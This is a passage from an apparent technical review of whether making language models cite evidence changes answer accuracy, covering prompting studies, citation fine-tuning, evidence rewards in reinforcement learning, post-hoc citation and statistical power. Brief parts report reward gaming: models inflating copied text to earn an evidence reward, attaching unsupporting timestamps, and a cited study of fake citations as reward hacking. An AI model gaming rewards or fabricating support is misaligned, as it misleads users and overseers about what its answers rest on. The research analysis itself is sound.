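Li and colleagues also tested three small open models, with mixed results. With citations, Vicuna gained 0.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 2.6 on HotpotQA. LongChat gained about a point on two datasets and lost 2.6 on the third. LongLoRA lost about 7 points on each of the two datasets where it could answer any questions. Excluding cases where the scores were close to zero, the researchers report that citing beat plain chain of thought 77% of the time. That is 10 of 13 comparisons, with a median change of +0.8 points.

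If citing supports complex reasoning, it should help most on the questions with the most steps. MuSiQue questions require two, three or four steps. With citations, ChatGPT gained 2.4 points on the two-step questions, lost 1.3 on the three-step ones and stayed level on the four-step ones. Claude-instant gained 5.5, 2.6 and 14.1 points, respectively.

The last figure appears to fit the claim, but Claude-instant's chain of thought was again unusually poor on four-step questions, scoring 19.6% against 27.2% for the bare answer. When measured against the bare answer instead, Claude-instant's gains from cited reasoning were 7.5, 3.2 and 6.5 points, and showed no sign of growing as the questions got longer.

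Quoting did worse than citing by number in all six rows of the table, and on two datasets ChatGPT did slightly worse with quoting than with plain chain of thought. Li and colleagues suspect that exact copying makes the task harder. In their example, the quotation for the first step about Bon Jovi breaks off before it names any band, so it isn't usable evidence.

### Looking up a single fact

If requiring citations impairs recognition, as claimed, the effect should be easiest to see when a model only has to find one sentence. *L-CiteEval* includes such a test, called Needle in a Haystack, in which the model answers a question about a sentence hidden in a long text.

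Two of the three models scored higher on this test when they cited evidence. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 61.6 to 85.1, and GLM-4-9B's from 87.3 to 90.8. GPT-4o's fell from 90.6 to 89.2, but Tang and colleagues elsewhere give its score with citations as 96.3, which would mean its score rose too.

Citing helped Llama-3.1-8B about as much on this plain search as on Counting Stars, a harder task in which the model has to find and count items scattered through the text. Its accuracy on Counting Stars rose by 21.5 points, from a base of only 12.2%.

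Recall changed much less on ordinary questions about a single document. It rose by 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and moved by less than half a point for the other two models. The one clear loss in the study was on questions about long conversations, where GLM-4-9B dropped 3.7 points.

*Attribute or Abstain* (Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych, 2024) provides better evidence that requiring citations worsens answers to look-up questions, although it reports no loss overall. It appeared about two months before *LongCite*, and Zhang and colleagues discuss its methods in their review of earlier work. Wan and colleagues don't cite it as evidence that requiring citations makes answers worse.

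Buchmann and colleagues used six tasks with up to 2,000 questions per task (100 for GPT-4) and ran each test once. In the base condition, the model answered without citing, and separate search software then found the evidence. In the citation condition, the model ended each statement with the numbers of the passages that supported it. The prompts in both conditions contained three worked examples, which avoids a weakness of *LongCite*, where only the citation prompt had an example.

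The table shows how many points each of the four prompted models gained or lost when it had to cite.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Longchat | Mistral | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (short facts from Wikipedia) | −4 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −2.8 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | +6 | +3 | −2 | +3 | +2.5 |
| Evidence Inference (results of medical trials) | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
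| WiCE (does a web page support a claim?) | 0 | +3 | +1 | −3 | +0.3 |
| ContractNLI (does a contract imply a statement?) | −1 | −3 | −2 | +6 | 0.0 |
| GovReport (summaries) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Average of the six tasks | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

On average, citing barely changed the scores, and Buchmann and colleagues conclude that it has minimal effect on answer quality. Longchat was the only one of the four models whose average score fell, and it was also by far the worst at citing. The unchanged GovReport scores are weak evidence that quality held steady, because they too are ROUGE-L scores.

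Answers in Natural Questions average three words and are usually contained in a single paragraph. All four models lost accuracy on this dataset when they had to cite. GPT-3.5 and Longchat lost 4 points each, which is unlikely to be chance with 2,000 questions. QASPER answers often combine several facts, and three of the four models gained accuracy there. Wan and colleagues described the same split two years later.

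The gain on QASPER may have little to do with following longer chains of inference, though. Some of its questions have no answer in the paper, and the researchers scored separately how well the models identified them. When the models had to cite, those scores changed by +5, +3, −2 and +2 points, close to the overall changes of +6, +3, −2 and +3. Citing may mainly have affected when the models reported finding no answer, which is still useful to a reader.

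Other results in the study also count against the split. Deciding what a contract implies takes inference too, and three of the four models got worse at it. A fifth model, Flan-T5, which the researchers trained on these tasks, showed the reverse pattern: it gained 3 points on Natural Questions and lost 2 on QASPER. When the researchers first cut each document down to ten passages, three of the four prompted models still lost accuracy on Natural Questions, but Longchat lost 7 points on QASPER.

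The loss on Natural Questions is therefore more consistent than the gain on QASPER. In every task except GovReport, the model answered in a single statement and put the citation at the end, so the citation itself can't have affected the answer. Only the prompt could have caused the loss, and Buchmann and colleagues wrote a separate set of prompts for each condition.

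## How large a test must be, and what else the citation prompt changes

Most of the changes in accuracy described so far are small, and many of the tests behind them used few questions. If a model answers the same 100 questions twice with the same prompt, its two scores will often differ by a few points. Some of the gains and losses attributed to citing may just be this variation between runs.

### Counting the answers that flip

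Qwen3-VL-Thinking's 9-point gain on Video-MMMU could mean, for example, that per 100 questions, 9 wrong answers became right and nothing else changed, or that 18 became right while 9 became wrong. The second case would be much weaker evidence that citing helps, because many answers changed in both directions.

McNemar's test accounts for this by counting only the questions whose result flips. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes it as the standard test for comparing two systems on the same questions. If citing made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability that the same number of fair tosses would split at least this unevenly, in either direction. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

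The table shows p, calculated with the exact form of the test, for several ways of gaining 9 points on 100 questions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a study of a Yiddish language model, also uses the exact form.

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Total flips | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 3 | 15 | 0.035 |
| 13 | 4 | 17 | 0.049 |
| 14 | 5 | 19 | 0.064 |
| 18 | 9 | 27 | 0.12 |

The gain is significant if no more than 17 answers flipped. Wan and colleagues don't report how many did, so we can't tell from their published scores whether the gain is significant.

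Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found, as a rule of thumb, that the variance of the difference between two models' results on a question is about accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For scores near 50%, this gives a rough guess of 25 flips in 100 questions, close to the last row of the table. The same model with two prompts is probably more consistent than two different models, so adding a citation prompt may cause fewer flips.

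Some answers flip even when the prompt stays the same. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports tests in which models judged whether items contained a flaw, some of which were repeated without changes. On one set of 18 flawed items, Anthropic's Opus 5 rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but only 11 of the 18 verdicts were the same. Over all eight retests, 12 of 152 verdicts flipped, or 8%.

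### What 100 questions can show

Even if every flip goes the same way, p is 0.06 for five flips and 0.03 for six, so a net change of five questions or fewer can't be significant on this test. On 100 questions that is 5 points, and 14 of the 16 changes in the MuRGAt experiment are no larger. The exceptions are Qwen3-VL-Thinking's gain and Molmo2's loss of 6.2 points on Video-MMMU, which would be significant only if almost no answers flipped the other way.

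With 16 comparisons, one is also quite likely to look significant by luck. The Holm correction, a common remedy, would require the smallest of the 16 p-values to be below about 0.003. Nine gains and no losses give a p-value of 0.004, so even the best case for Qwen3-VL-Thinking would narrowly fail. All of this assumes that each score comes from one answer to each of 100 questions, as the paper describes, but some of the scores don't fit that description.

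A non-significant result doesn't show that citing has no effect. The average over all eight models is more informative than any single score. If 10% to 25% of each model's answers flipped, the margin of error on the average change would be roughly 2 to 3.5 points, or somewhat more because all the models answered the same questions. The average change was close to zero on both benchmarks, so an average effect as large as 5 points is unlikely on either.

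A larger test helps only if the net change grows with it, because McNemar's test ignores questions whose answers don't flip between right and wrong. When Li and colleagues compared cited reasoning with uncited reasoning, ChatGPT's largest gain from citing was 9 questions out of 500, which is significant only if no more than 17 answers flipped. Claude-instant gained at least 30 questions on each of the two datasets where citing beat both alternatives. Those gains would be significant unless more than about 200 of the 500 answers flipped.

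### How many questions would be enough

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. For a comparison of two prompts, we can score each question +1 if the answer goes from wrong to right, −1 if it goes from right to wrong, and 0 if the result stays the same. If 10% of answers flip, the variance of this score is about 0.10. The formula is then:

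questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ (change in accuracy)²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 threshold for p, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real change of the given size four times out of five. If 10% of answers flip, detecting a change of 2 points takes 7.85 × 0.10 ÷ 0.02², or roughly 2,000 questions. If 20% flip, it takes about 3,900.

Detecting a change as small as Gemini-3-Pro's 1.4-point loss on WorldSense would take about 4,000 questions if 10% of answers switch between right and wrong. A test with 100 questions can reliably detect only changes of about 9 points or more.

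The 17-point loss in *OmniTrace* is statistically significant no matter which individual answers changed. Qwen2.5-Omni answered about 217 of 300 video questions correctly without citations and 166 with them. The evidence for a loss would be weakest if citations made all 83 wrong answers right and 134 right answers wrong, and even then p would be below 0.001.

The other model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, lost only about 4 net answers on the same 300 video questions, too few to be significant. Its loss of about 14 answers on the 249 audio questions would be significant if no more than about 40 answers flipped between right and wrong.

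### Current advice on error bars

Miller recommends comparing two conditions question by question and reporting the difference with a confidence interval, and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft guide in January 2026, announcing it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends reporting scores with confidence intervals or standard errors instead of treating them as exact.

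A second NIST publication, announced in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. Estimates of general accuracy need wider error bars, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. A claim about recognition and reasoning tasks needs an estimate of general accuracy and several benchmarks for each type of task, since WorldSense and Video-MMMU differ in many ways besides how much reasoning they require.

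Some recent papers follow this advice. *DRBENCHER* (2026), which tests research agents on 268 questions, reports scores of 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.9% for Llama 4 Maverick, but also gives a p-value of 0.155 for the difference (McNemar's test). *SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on 45 paired scenarios, includes a table of how lopsided the flips must be to be significant. Wan and colleagues give confidence intervals for how closely their automatic citation scores agree with human graders, but not for the changes in accuracy.

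### One instruction brings several others

A citation prompt usually changes several things at once, so a statistically significant difference in scores between two prompts doesn't show that citing caused the difference.

The two MuRGAt prompts ask for the same layout. Besides requiring citations, the citation prompt fixes their format, gives examples of correct and incorrect formatting, and forbids exact times outside the citations, so the model has to write "towards the end" instead of "from 0:50 onwards".

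The ban on exact times could affect accuracy by itself. If a question asks which of two events came first, or how long something lasted, a model would naturally write down the times and compare them. This prompt allows times only in brackets at the ends of sentences. Any resulting loss would come from this style rule, which a prompt requiring citations could omit. The rules might also improve accuracy, for instance by making the model describe the video one observation at a time.

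Length is another possible cause, because Yan and colleagues capped output at 512 tokens. A time span such as "[12.0-15.5s]" takes about a dozen tokens, so adding one to each of ten sentences could use almost a quarter of the limit. The model also always chose the most likely next token, with no penalty for repetition. Small models run this way sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the limit.

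Some answers may have stopped before the model chose an option, but two of the paper's results make it unlikely that long citations caused the whole loss. Only about 93 of Qwen2.5-Omni's video answers contained a valid citation, so more than half of those would have had to stop early to explain a net loss of 51. MiniCPM-o 4.5 had the same cap and cited far more often, but lost hardly any accuracy. Counting the answers without a chosen option would settle the question.

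Length can also affect the grading. Removing the citations before grading, as in *LongCite*, doesn't prevent this, because the remaining text can still be longer, shorter or more fragmented than an answer written without them. If the grader rates answers of a certain length higher, a change in length will change the ratings even when the facts and the grader stay the same. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same grader and criteria throughout, checking the grader for bias, and comparing its scores with human judgments on a sample.

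### Answers that nobody can score

Researchers also have to decide how to score answers that contain no recognizable choice. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right in the base condition. With citations, it gets 66 right and 28 wrong, and the other 6 answers have no recognizable choice. If the researchers count those 6 as wrong, accuracy falls to 66%. If they exclude them, accuracy is 66 out of 94, or 70.2%, and the loss disappears.

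Wan and colleagues scored answers by matching text against the correct option, but don't explain how they treated failures. In their comparison, 11 accuracies aren't whole percentages. Missing answers could explain some of these, but not Gemini-2.5-Flash's 66.5% on WorldSense with citations, because no number of right answers out of 100 or fewer gives that figure. It could be the average of two runs that scored 66% and 67%, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs.

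Other figures in the paper raise similar doubts. Wan and colleagues sampled 10 questions from each benchmark for human grading, but the accuracies include 58% and 67.4%, which 10 right-or-wrong answers can't produce. Gemini-3-Flash's score on Video-MMMU without citations is 86.8% in the main results, but an appendix gives 90.0% for what seems to be the same condition. This 3.2-point gap is larger than 11 of the 16 changes attributed to citing.

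Yan and colleagues report that a grading model returned a verdict on 374 of Qwen2.5-Omni's 400 answers about documents, which leaves 26 without a score. They give no such count for the video questions.

### Controls that would isolate citing

The most useful addition would be a third condition in which the model writes a meaningless tag of about the same length as a citation. In the MuRGAt test, each factual sentence could end with "(marker, 00:00)". The prompt would keep the ban on exact times, the fixed format and the examples, so the main difference from the citation condition would be that the model doesn't have to find evidence.

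Suppose accuracy is 70% in the base condition, 67% with tags and 66% with citations. Three of the four points lost would come from the format and the extra text, and only one from having to cite evidence. If tags raised Qwen3-VL-Thinking's score as much as citations did, little of its gain would come from citing evidence. A fixed tag is easier to write than a real time span, so a tag with a running number might be a fairer comparison.

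Neither Wan and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues included this condition. The nearest substitutes are Li and colleagues' uncited reasoning and the prompt for longer answers in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*

The model should also have the same room to reason in each condition. An equal cap on total length doesn't ensure this, because citations use up part of it. Researchers could leave citation tokens out of the count, or set the cap so high that almost no answer reaches it and report how many do. They should also report right, wrong and unreadable answers separately, to show whether citing led to worse answers or only to more formatting failures.

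Having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores would reduce the noise. In one of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Wang found that variation between repeated answers usually contributes more noise than the choice of questions, so averaging can help a great deal.

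It should help especially when comparing two prompts for the same model, because the model tends to get the same questions wrong with both. If all of the flipping in the 2,000-question example were random variation between answers, ten answers per question in each condition would cut the number of questions needed to about 200. If half of it came from lasting effects of the prompt on particular questions, the test would still need about 1,100.

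## Models trained to cite

Models that haven't been trained to cite often give worse answers about long texts when a prompt tells them to cite. If the answers are worse because the format is unfamiliar, training models on that format should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on examples of the desired behavior.

### The same answers with and without citations

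The researchers had GLM-4 write questions about long documents and answer them without citing anything. They then added citations to the finished answers, producing 44,600 examples. They fine-tuned two versions each of two open base models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. They trained the LongCite versions on the answers with citations and the LongSFT versions on the same answers without them.

The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on the five collections used in the earlier test. Only the LongCite models gave citations. The "chat" columns give ratings for the ordinary chat versions of the two models, which their developers had trained separately.

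| Task | Llama 8B chat | LongSFT-8B | LongCite-8B | GLM 9B chat | LongSFT-9B | LongCite-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench-Chat | 61.6 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 67.8 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| MultiFieldQA | 73.3 | 83.6 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| HotpotQA | 64.5 | 69.0 | 70.8 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| DuReader | 39.4 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 68.1 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| GovReport | 62.1 | 54.4 | 63.0 | 61.6 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
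| Average | 60.2 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 65.6 | 70.4 |

LongCite beat LongSFT on every task with both models, by an average of 4.1 points for the 8B model and 4.8 for the 9B. The gain was largest on GovReport summaries, where prompting models to cite had done the most harm. Without GovReport, the average gain would be about 3 points for each model.

Averaged over the five tasks, correctness increased by 7% and 9%. Zhang and colleagues write that it increased by 16% and 28%, but those figures match only the GovReport results.

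The 8B model gained more on MultiFieldQA, where each question concerns one document, than on the multi-hop questions of HotpotQA, while the 9B model gained more on HotpotQA. The gains were therefore not consistently larger for either recognition or reasoning.

LongCite-9B only matches the ordinary chat model GLM-4-9B-chat, which averaged 70.8 without citing. LongSFT-9B is a weak baseline, especially on summaries, where it scored 15 points below the chat model. It seems that fine-tuning without citations lowered scores, and that including citations in the training data prevented most of that loss.

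LongCite-8B beats its chat counterpart by 11.5 points, but LongSFT-8B, which was fine-tuned without citations, beats the same chat model by 7.4. Much of that improvement came on DuReader, a Chinese dataset, and the training documents were mainly in English and Chinese.

The training data may also differ. Zhang and colleagues mixed 76,000 general conversations into LongCite's training to preserve its other abilities. They describe LongSFT's training data as only the question-answer pairs, so it may not have had those conversations. If so, some of the gain could come from the conversations.

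A smaller test, on the 50 requests in LongBench-Chat, comes closer to comparing training a model to cite with prompting it to cite. LongSFT-9B scored 64.6 without citations. When prompted to cite, with one worked example, it scored 57.4 and almost none of its citations were usable. LongCite-9B, which was trained to cite, scored 67.6 with citations. This suggests that fine-tuning removes the loss, although 50 requests is a small sample.

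It's less clear that citing improves the answers of a model trained to cite. Zhang and colleagues took every score for answers without citations from LongSFT, so there is no result for a LongCite model answering without citations. Testing a LongCite model this way would show whether the benefit comes from writing citations during the answer or from having trained on them.

Better citations didn't improve the answers much either. When the researchers trained LongCite-9B on examples with citations added by a cruder method, its citation quality on LongBench-Chat fell from 63.6 to 50.1, but its correctness fell only from 67.6 to 66.8.

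In *SelfCite*, Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) further trained LongCite-8B on pairs of answers with identical statements but different citations, teaching it to prefer the better-cited answer. Average citation quality rose from 73.8 to 77.9. The training did not directly reward changing the statements, since they were the same in each pair. The method compares better citations with worse ones, so it can't measure how citing affects the answers.

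Among the text studies, two comparisons of trained models were less favorable to citing. The answers from Yu and colleagues' Llama 3 became less correct, and Buchmann and colleagues' Flan-T5 had mixed results.

### Rewarding the right evidence

In fine-tuning, a model imitates finished answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score, or reward, can include points for finding the right evidence.

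In *LongRLVR*, Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026) split long documents into numbered chunks and had models list the chunks they needed before answering. They trained each of three models twice on the same 46,000 questions, once with a reward for correct answers only and once with an additional reward for listing the right chunks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | RULER-QA, answer reward | RULER-QA, evidence too | LongBench v2, answer reward | LongBench v2, evidence too | LongReason, answer reward | LongReason, evidence too |
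|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8 | 80.3 | 32.4 | 36.2 | 49.6 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.7 | 32.4 | 38.6 | 69.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.2 | 88.9 | 39.8 | 46.5 | 72.3 | 78.4 |

The evidence reward raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, by 3.6 to 15.7 points. These gains are much larger than LongCite's.

Chen and colleagues explain why a model learns so little about finding evidence when it is rewarded only for its answers. Suppose a model needs four chunks to answer a question and picks each with a probability of 20%. When it picks one of them, it is rewarded only if it also picks the other three, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so a good choice almost always goes unrewarded.

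More exactly, the learning signal for a needed chunk is at most p(1 − p) × δ × P, where p is the probability of picking the chunk, δ is the most it can add to the expected reward, and P is the probability that the model has picked the other chunks that make it useful. In the example, with δ = 1, this limit is 0.16 × 0.008, or about 0.0013. A separate reward of 1 for each correct chunk adds a signal of p(1 − p), or 0.16, which is 125 times as large and doesn't depend on the other chunks.

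This is a reason to expect evidence rewards to help most when a question needs several pieces of evidence. The three benchmarks can't show whether they help less on simple look-up questions, because all three are meant to be demanding. RULER-QA tests multi-hop reasoning, LongReason was designed to test reasoning over long texts, and LongBench v2 has difficult multiple-choice questions about real documents.

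The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of citing. Chen and colleagues measured how many of the right chunks the answer-only models listed, so those models apparently listed chunks too. The experiment shows the value of rewarding a model for listing the right evidence, compared with leaving its choice of evidence unrewarded. Showing whether the list itself helps would require a model that never lists evidence.

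Rewarding evidence alone doesn't work well either. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-7B only for its chunk list, its accuracy on LongBench v2 rose quickly and later fell. Their final reward therefore gives little credit for good evidence unless the answer is also correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a perfect chunk list adds 1 point if the answer is right but only 0.1 if it is wrong. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes an open model for writing research reports, uses a citation reward that doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. That reward gives 60% of the weight to how well the citations support the claims and 40% to whether the cited sources exist.

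### When copying evidence makes answers worse

A model can also use evidence in its reasoning without writing formal citations. In *Copy Less, Ground More*, Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied thinking models that copy long passages from the source into their reasoning. In one extreme case, a model used all 16,384 of its allowed tokens copying the text and never answered.

The researchers trained three Qwen3.5 models with a reward for correct answers and tested two additions to that reward. The first was a reward for reusing short word sequences from the relevant passages. The second combined this reward with a penalty for reusing words from irrelevant passages. The table shows the average change in points from each addition, compared with rewarding correct answers alone, on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

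| Benchmark | Evidence reward | Evidence reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler (finding items in a long text) | −4.9 | +5.1 |
| LongBench v2 (varied questions) | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| BrowseComp-LC (combining facts from web pages) | −5.7 | +0.7 |
| GraphWalks (following links through a network) | −10.9 | +1.6 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | −0.7 | +6.3 |
| Average | −4.3 | +3.2 |

The evidence reward alone made the models worse, because they could earn it by copying more text, relevant or not. On Ruler, one model's reasoning grew from about 2,800 tokens to 5,700. With the penalty, it shrank to about 2,100 and accuracy rose.

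Under the evidence reward alone, scores fell on both Ruler, which tests recognition, and GraphWalks, which tests reasoning. GraphWalks fell further, mostly because the smallest model lost 25 points. With the penalty, both improved. Ruler gained more than GraphWalks, but AA-LCR, another reasoning test, gained more than either. These results don't show that attention to evidence hurts recognition and helps reasoning, or the reverse.

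Fang and colleagues included equally trained models without the evidence reward, so the comparison is a fair test of the reward. It is weaker evidence about citations, because a citation such as "[3]" points to a passage without copying it. The result fits the earlier finding that models did worse when they had to quote their evidence than when they cited it by number.

### Rewarding answers and citations together

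In *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) rewarded written citations directly. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. A statement containing a correct answer earned 0.5 points. It earned another 0.5 if its citation supported it and lost 0.5 if its citation did not. A correct statement with a bad citation therefore scored zero, the same as a wrong statement. In a second stage, the model also earned points for refusing questions that the supplied documents couldn't answer.

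The researchers applied this training to four models that had already learned to cite from examples made with GPT-4. Each model had two starting versions, so there were eight comparisons per dataset. Answer correctness fell by an average of 8.3 points on ASQA, which has short factual answers, and by 10.7 on QAMPARI, where answers are lists. On ELI5, which asks for long explanations, correctness rose by 0.5.

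This looks like the claimed split between simple and complex tasks, but the models were already citing before the training as well as after it. Sim and colleagues didn't train matching models without citations, so other parts of the training could have caused the losses.

Refusals are one likely cause. The correctness score falls when a model refuses a question it could have answered or answers one it should have refused. On ASQA, the documents contained an answer to 64% of the questions, but the share of all questions that the models answered fell from 63% to 51% on average. On QAMPARI, the documents contained an answer to only 30%, but the share that the models answered rose from 32% to 48%. Both changes can lower the score even if the models' answers to the remaining questions are as good as before.

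Refusals don't explain the whole drop, since one version of Qwen3-8B answered almost the same share of ASQA questions after the training but lost 11.5 points. Sim and colleagues suggest that the models answered more cautiously, giving only one or two answers when the documents contained more. They also note that the scoring required exact matches, so small differences in wording could count as errors.

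The version closest to a control had no penalty for bad citations. Without the penalty, correctness generally rose in the two models tested, but they answered nearly every question, including those with no answer in the documents. Qwen3-8B's score for refusing appropriately on QAMPARI fell from 68 to 23. The penalty seems to have reduced the number of correct answers somewhat while making the larger model better at refusing when it should.

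*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) found a similar trade-off on questions that need several facts. Models trained only to answer had the highest raw accuracy because they never refused, but about 25% of their answers to answerable questions lacked support. Training them to judge whether the evidence was sufficient cut this to about 8%. Raw accuracy reflects the correct answers lost to refusals but not this drop in unsupported answers.

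The video tests hinted that thinking models cope better with citing, and Sim and colleagues found a similar pattern on ExpertQA, a set of long-answer questions that they kept out of the training. After citation training, correctness fell by an average of 8.9 points in three ordinary models but only 0.3 points in the three corresponding thinking models. However, the changes in individual thinking models ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 5.0, and here too there were no comparison models given the same training without citations.

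### Pointing to moments and objects in a video

In *Open-o3-Video*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the time of each piece of evidence in a video and draw a box around the relevant object as it reasons. The model first imitated 30,000 examples, then went through reinforcement learning on 36,000 more, with rewards for correct answers, accurate times and accurate boxes. It was tested on the same two benchmarks that Wan and colleagues used.

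The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the original model and two models that reason only in words. The table also gives separate scores for WorldSense's recognition questions and Video-MMMU's perception questions.

| Model | WorldSense | Recognition only | Video-MMMU | Perception only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (original) | 36.1 | 33.7 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Video-R1 (words only) | 35.5 | 32.8 | 52.4 | 65.3 |
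| VideoRFT (words only) | 38.2 | 36.6 | 51.1 | 66.0 |
| Open-o3-Video | 37.5 | 36.8 | 52.3 | 68.0 |

Compared with the original model, Open-o3-Video gained 3.1 points on recognition and 3.3 on perception, but only 1.4 and 1.1 on the full benchmarks, so it must have gained less on the other questions. Compared with Video-R1, it scored 2.7 points higher on perception but no higher on Video-MMMU as a whole, so it must have done slightly worse on the rest. If training to cite evidence had hurt recognition, the model should have done worse on recognition and perception than on the other questions, relative to the models it was compared with.

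These scores are useful because they divide the questions within each benchmark, which Wan and colleagues did not do. But the comparison with the original model combines the effect of pointing to evidence with the effect of training on 66,000 examples. Open-o3-Video was trained differently from Video-R1 and VideoRFT, although about 30,000 of its examples came from Video-R1's data.

Meng and colleagues trained a version of their model without the examples that combine times and boxes. On V-STAR, a benchmark whose overall scores count both correct answers and correct locations, the full model scored 33.7 and the reduced version scored 28.3. Some or all of that difference could come from better locations rather than better answers.

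*Ground-R1* (2025) reports larger gains for still images. It used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model to base its reasoning on particular parts of a picture. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points on V*, a test that often depends on small details in large images, and by 6.8 and 8.4 points on two sets of very high-resolution images. Finding a small object is close to pure recognition, so these results also count against a recognition tax. But the baseline was again the model before training, and the same training without the requirement to locate evidence might also have improved accuracy.

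## Systems that separate the answer from its citations

Developers can avoid making answers worse without training the model to cite, which takes tens of thousands of examples. They can let the model answer with no instruction to cite, then get the citations from a second pass over the finished answer or from a record of the model's attention. Neither method changes the answer. A more elaborate design has the model plan each sentence from chosen pieces of the source, so that the plan supplies the citations. This does change the answer and seems to reduce accuracy somewhat.

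### Adding citations to a finished answer

When the second pass leaves the wording alone, the correctness ratio is 100% by construction, so only the citations need testing. In *LongCite*, Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4 cite in three ways:

| Method | Correctness ratio | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Citing in the same pass as the answer | 95% | 65.4 |
| Post-hoc, over the full text | 100% | 57.3 |
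| Post-hoc, coarse to fine | 100% | 65.8 |

Searching the full text for support after the answer was written made the citations about 8 points worse. The coarse-to-fine pipeline avoided this loss by narrowing the search. It uses sentences from the answer to retrieve short chunks of the document. The model marks which chunks support each statement, then picks out the supporting sentences within them. The citations are as good as those written during the answer, and the answer is no worse, but the model needs several rounds instead of one. Zhang and colleagues used this pipeline to add the citations in their training data.

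Post-hoc citation keeps accuracy at 100% of the uncited score, which also rules out any gain. Qwen3-VL-Thinking scored 60% on Video-MMMU when it cited as it wrote and 51% when it didn't cite. With post-hoc citation, its score stays at 51%, without the 9-point gain, if that gain was real.

In the MuRGAt test, Wan and colleagues gave each of eight models its own uncited answer and asked it to add timestamps. The table shows the citation grade (coverage times citation quality) for both methods.

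| Model | WorldSense, same pass | WorldSense, post-hoc | Video-MMMU, same pass | Video-MMMU, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 54.1 | 60.8 | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 64.4 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 51.7 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 29.0 | 45.4 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 31.3 | 56.3 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 25.5 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 42.3 |
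| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 30.8 | 48.2 | 7.6 | 18.9 |
| Molmo2 | 39.7 | 33.2 | 19.3 | 11.4 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that post-hoc citation improves citations on recognition tasks and worsens them on reasoning tasks. The improvement on recognition holds for seven of the eight models, but the results on Video-MMMU, the reasoning test, are evenly split. Citations improved for every Qwen model and got worse for the three Gemini models and Molmo2.

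Coverage, the share of checkable sentences that have a source, explains much of this. When the Qwen models cited as they wrote, their coverage on Video-MMMU was only 23% to 36%, so a second pass could add many citations. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's coverage rose from 35% to 95%, which nearly doubled its grade even though the quality of its citations fell. The Gemini models had already cited most of their checkable sentences. Their coverage changed by at most 11 points, and their citation quality dropped by 17 to 24 points.

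The circuit question from Video-MMMU shows how the citations got worse. In the same-pass answer, the model cited the moment at 3:45 when the oscilloscope shows the current. In the post-hoc version, it kept that citation but added others, including "the circuit" at 0:10 and "the current" at 1:20. Wan and colleagues found that such additions often point to introductory frames or irrelevant diagrams. They suggest that the model had solved the problem from its own knowledge, so not every step had a matching moment in the video.

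The post-hoc prompt makes this more likely because it requires the model to add a timestamp to any factual claim that lacks one, without changing the text. If the video doesn't support a claim, the model can't delete it, so it must either break the instruction by leaving the claim without a source or attach a timestamp that doesn't support it.

The two methods also add citations to different answers. A model told to cite may make only claims it can support, whereas post-hoc citation has to find support for whatever the model wrote. Some of the drop on Video-MMMU could therefore come from answers that are harder to cite.

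### A broader comparison of the two timings

Saxena and colleagues compared four methods that add citations after the answer is written with four that cite while writing it. They used four datasets and nearly always Llama-3.1-8B. They included no answers without citations, so their results can't show how citing affects accuracy.

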